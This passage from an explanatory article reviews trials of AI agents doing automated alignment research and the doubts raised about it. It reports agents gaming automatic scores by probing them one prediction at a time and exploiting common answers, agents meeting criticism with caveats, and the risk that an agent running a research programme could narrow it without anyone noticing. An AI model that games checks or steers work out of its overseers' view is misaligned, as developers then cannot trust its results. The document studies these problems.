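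Agents that share their work can also find different things from agents that work separately. Anthropic had 45 agents with a common forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code. The agents with the forum found 266 flaws and those working alone found 21, but the forum group used about four times as much computing and could search anywhere. In the sections that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so an organisation with the resources for both methods would have found more flaws by using both.

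### Questions that have no automatic score

The agents did best where a computer could score every attempt, but even there the score could be misleading. In Wen and colleagues' trial, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they didn't need to solve the problem the researchers cared about. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger commercial model, performance improved by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

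Chen and colleagues had better results, partly because they made cheating difficult. Their agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five tests of the same fault at once, and never saw the test questions. The winning methods also worked on a further test, in most of the simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to aim at, the improvement did not carry over. In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

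These results are useful for alignment because developers want to remove deception and power seeking. But somebody had already identified these faults and built tests for them. Agents cannot work this way on a fault that nobody has thought of, or on one that appears only in systems more capable than today's.

In the trial with open-ended questions, the researchers who had written the two unpublished papers graded the agents' versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature, and the agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the agents failed to interpret the results correctly. One, for example, tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the humans did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead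 of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, that alignment contains many questions of this second kind. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers must study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. People are often bad at such judgements, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. A developer may then release a dangerous system before research exposes those mistakes.

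Correlated errors matter most when people combine many results into one verdict. Suppose a safety report rests on 100 experiments by copies of one agent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who treats the experiments as independent will underestimate the margin of error by a factor of about seven. The report may then greatly overstate the certainty of its conclusions, even if each experiment is sound. Bowkis and colleagues also consider it hard to check how effort is divided between research directions. An agent in charge of the whole programme could therefore narrow it without anyone noticing.

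Wen and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a general solution to their problem would let people train agents for questions that have no automatic score, and that the main difficulty is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests. Bowkis and colleagues also consider training on easier tasks one of the two leading options, but point out that nobody could directly check whether the skill had carried over to the harder ones.

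The tendency to converge could well be worse on such questions. In Chen and colleagues' trial, the agents working on two of the faults gave up their favourite technique when another scored higher. Without a score, agents that all prefer the same approach may never find a reason to leave it.
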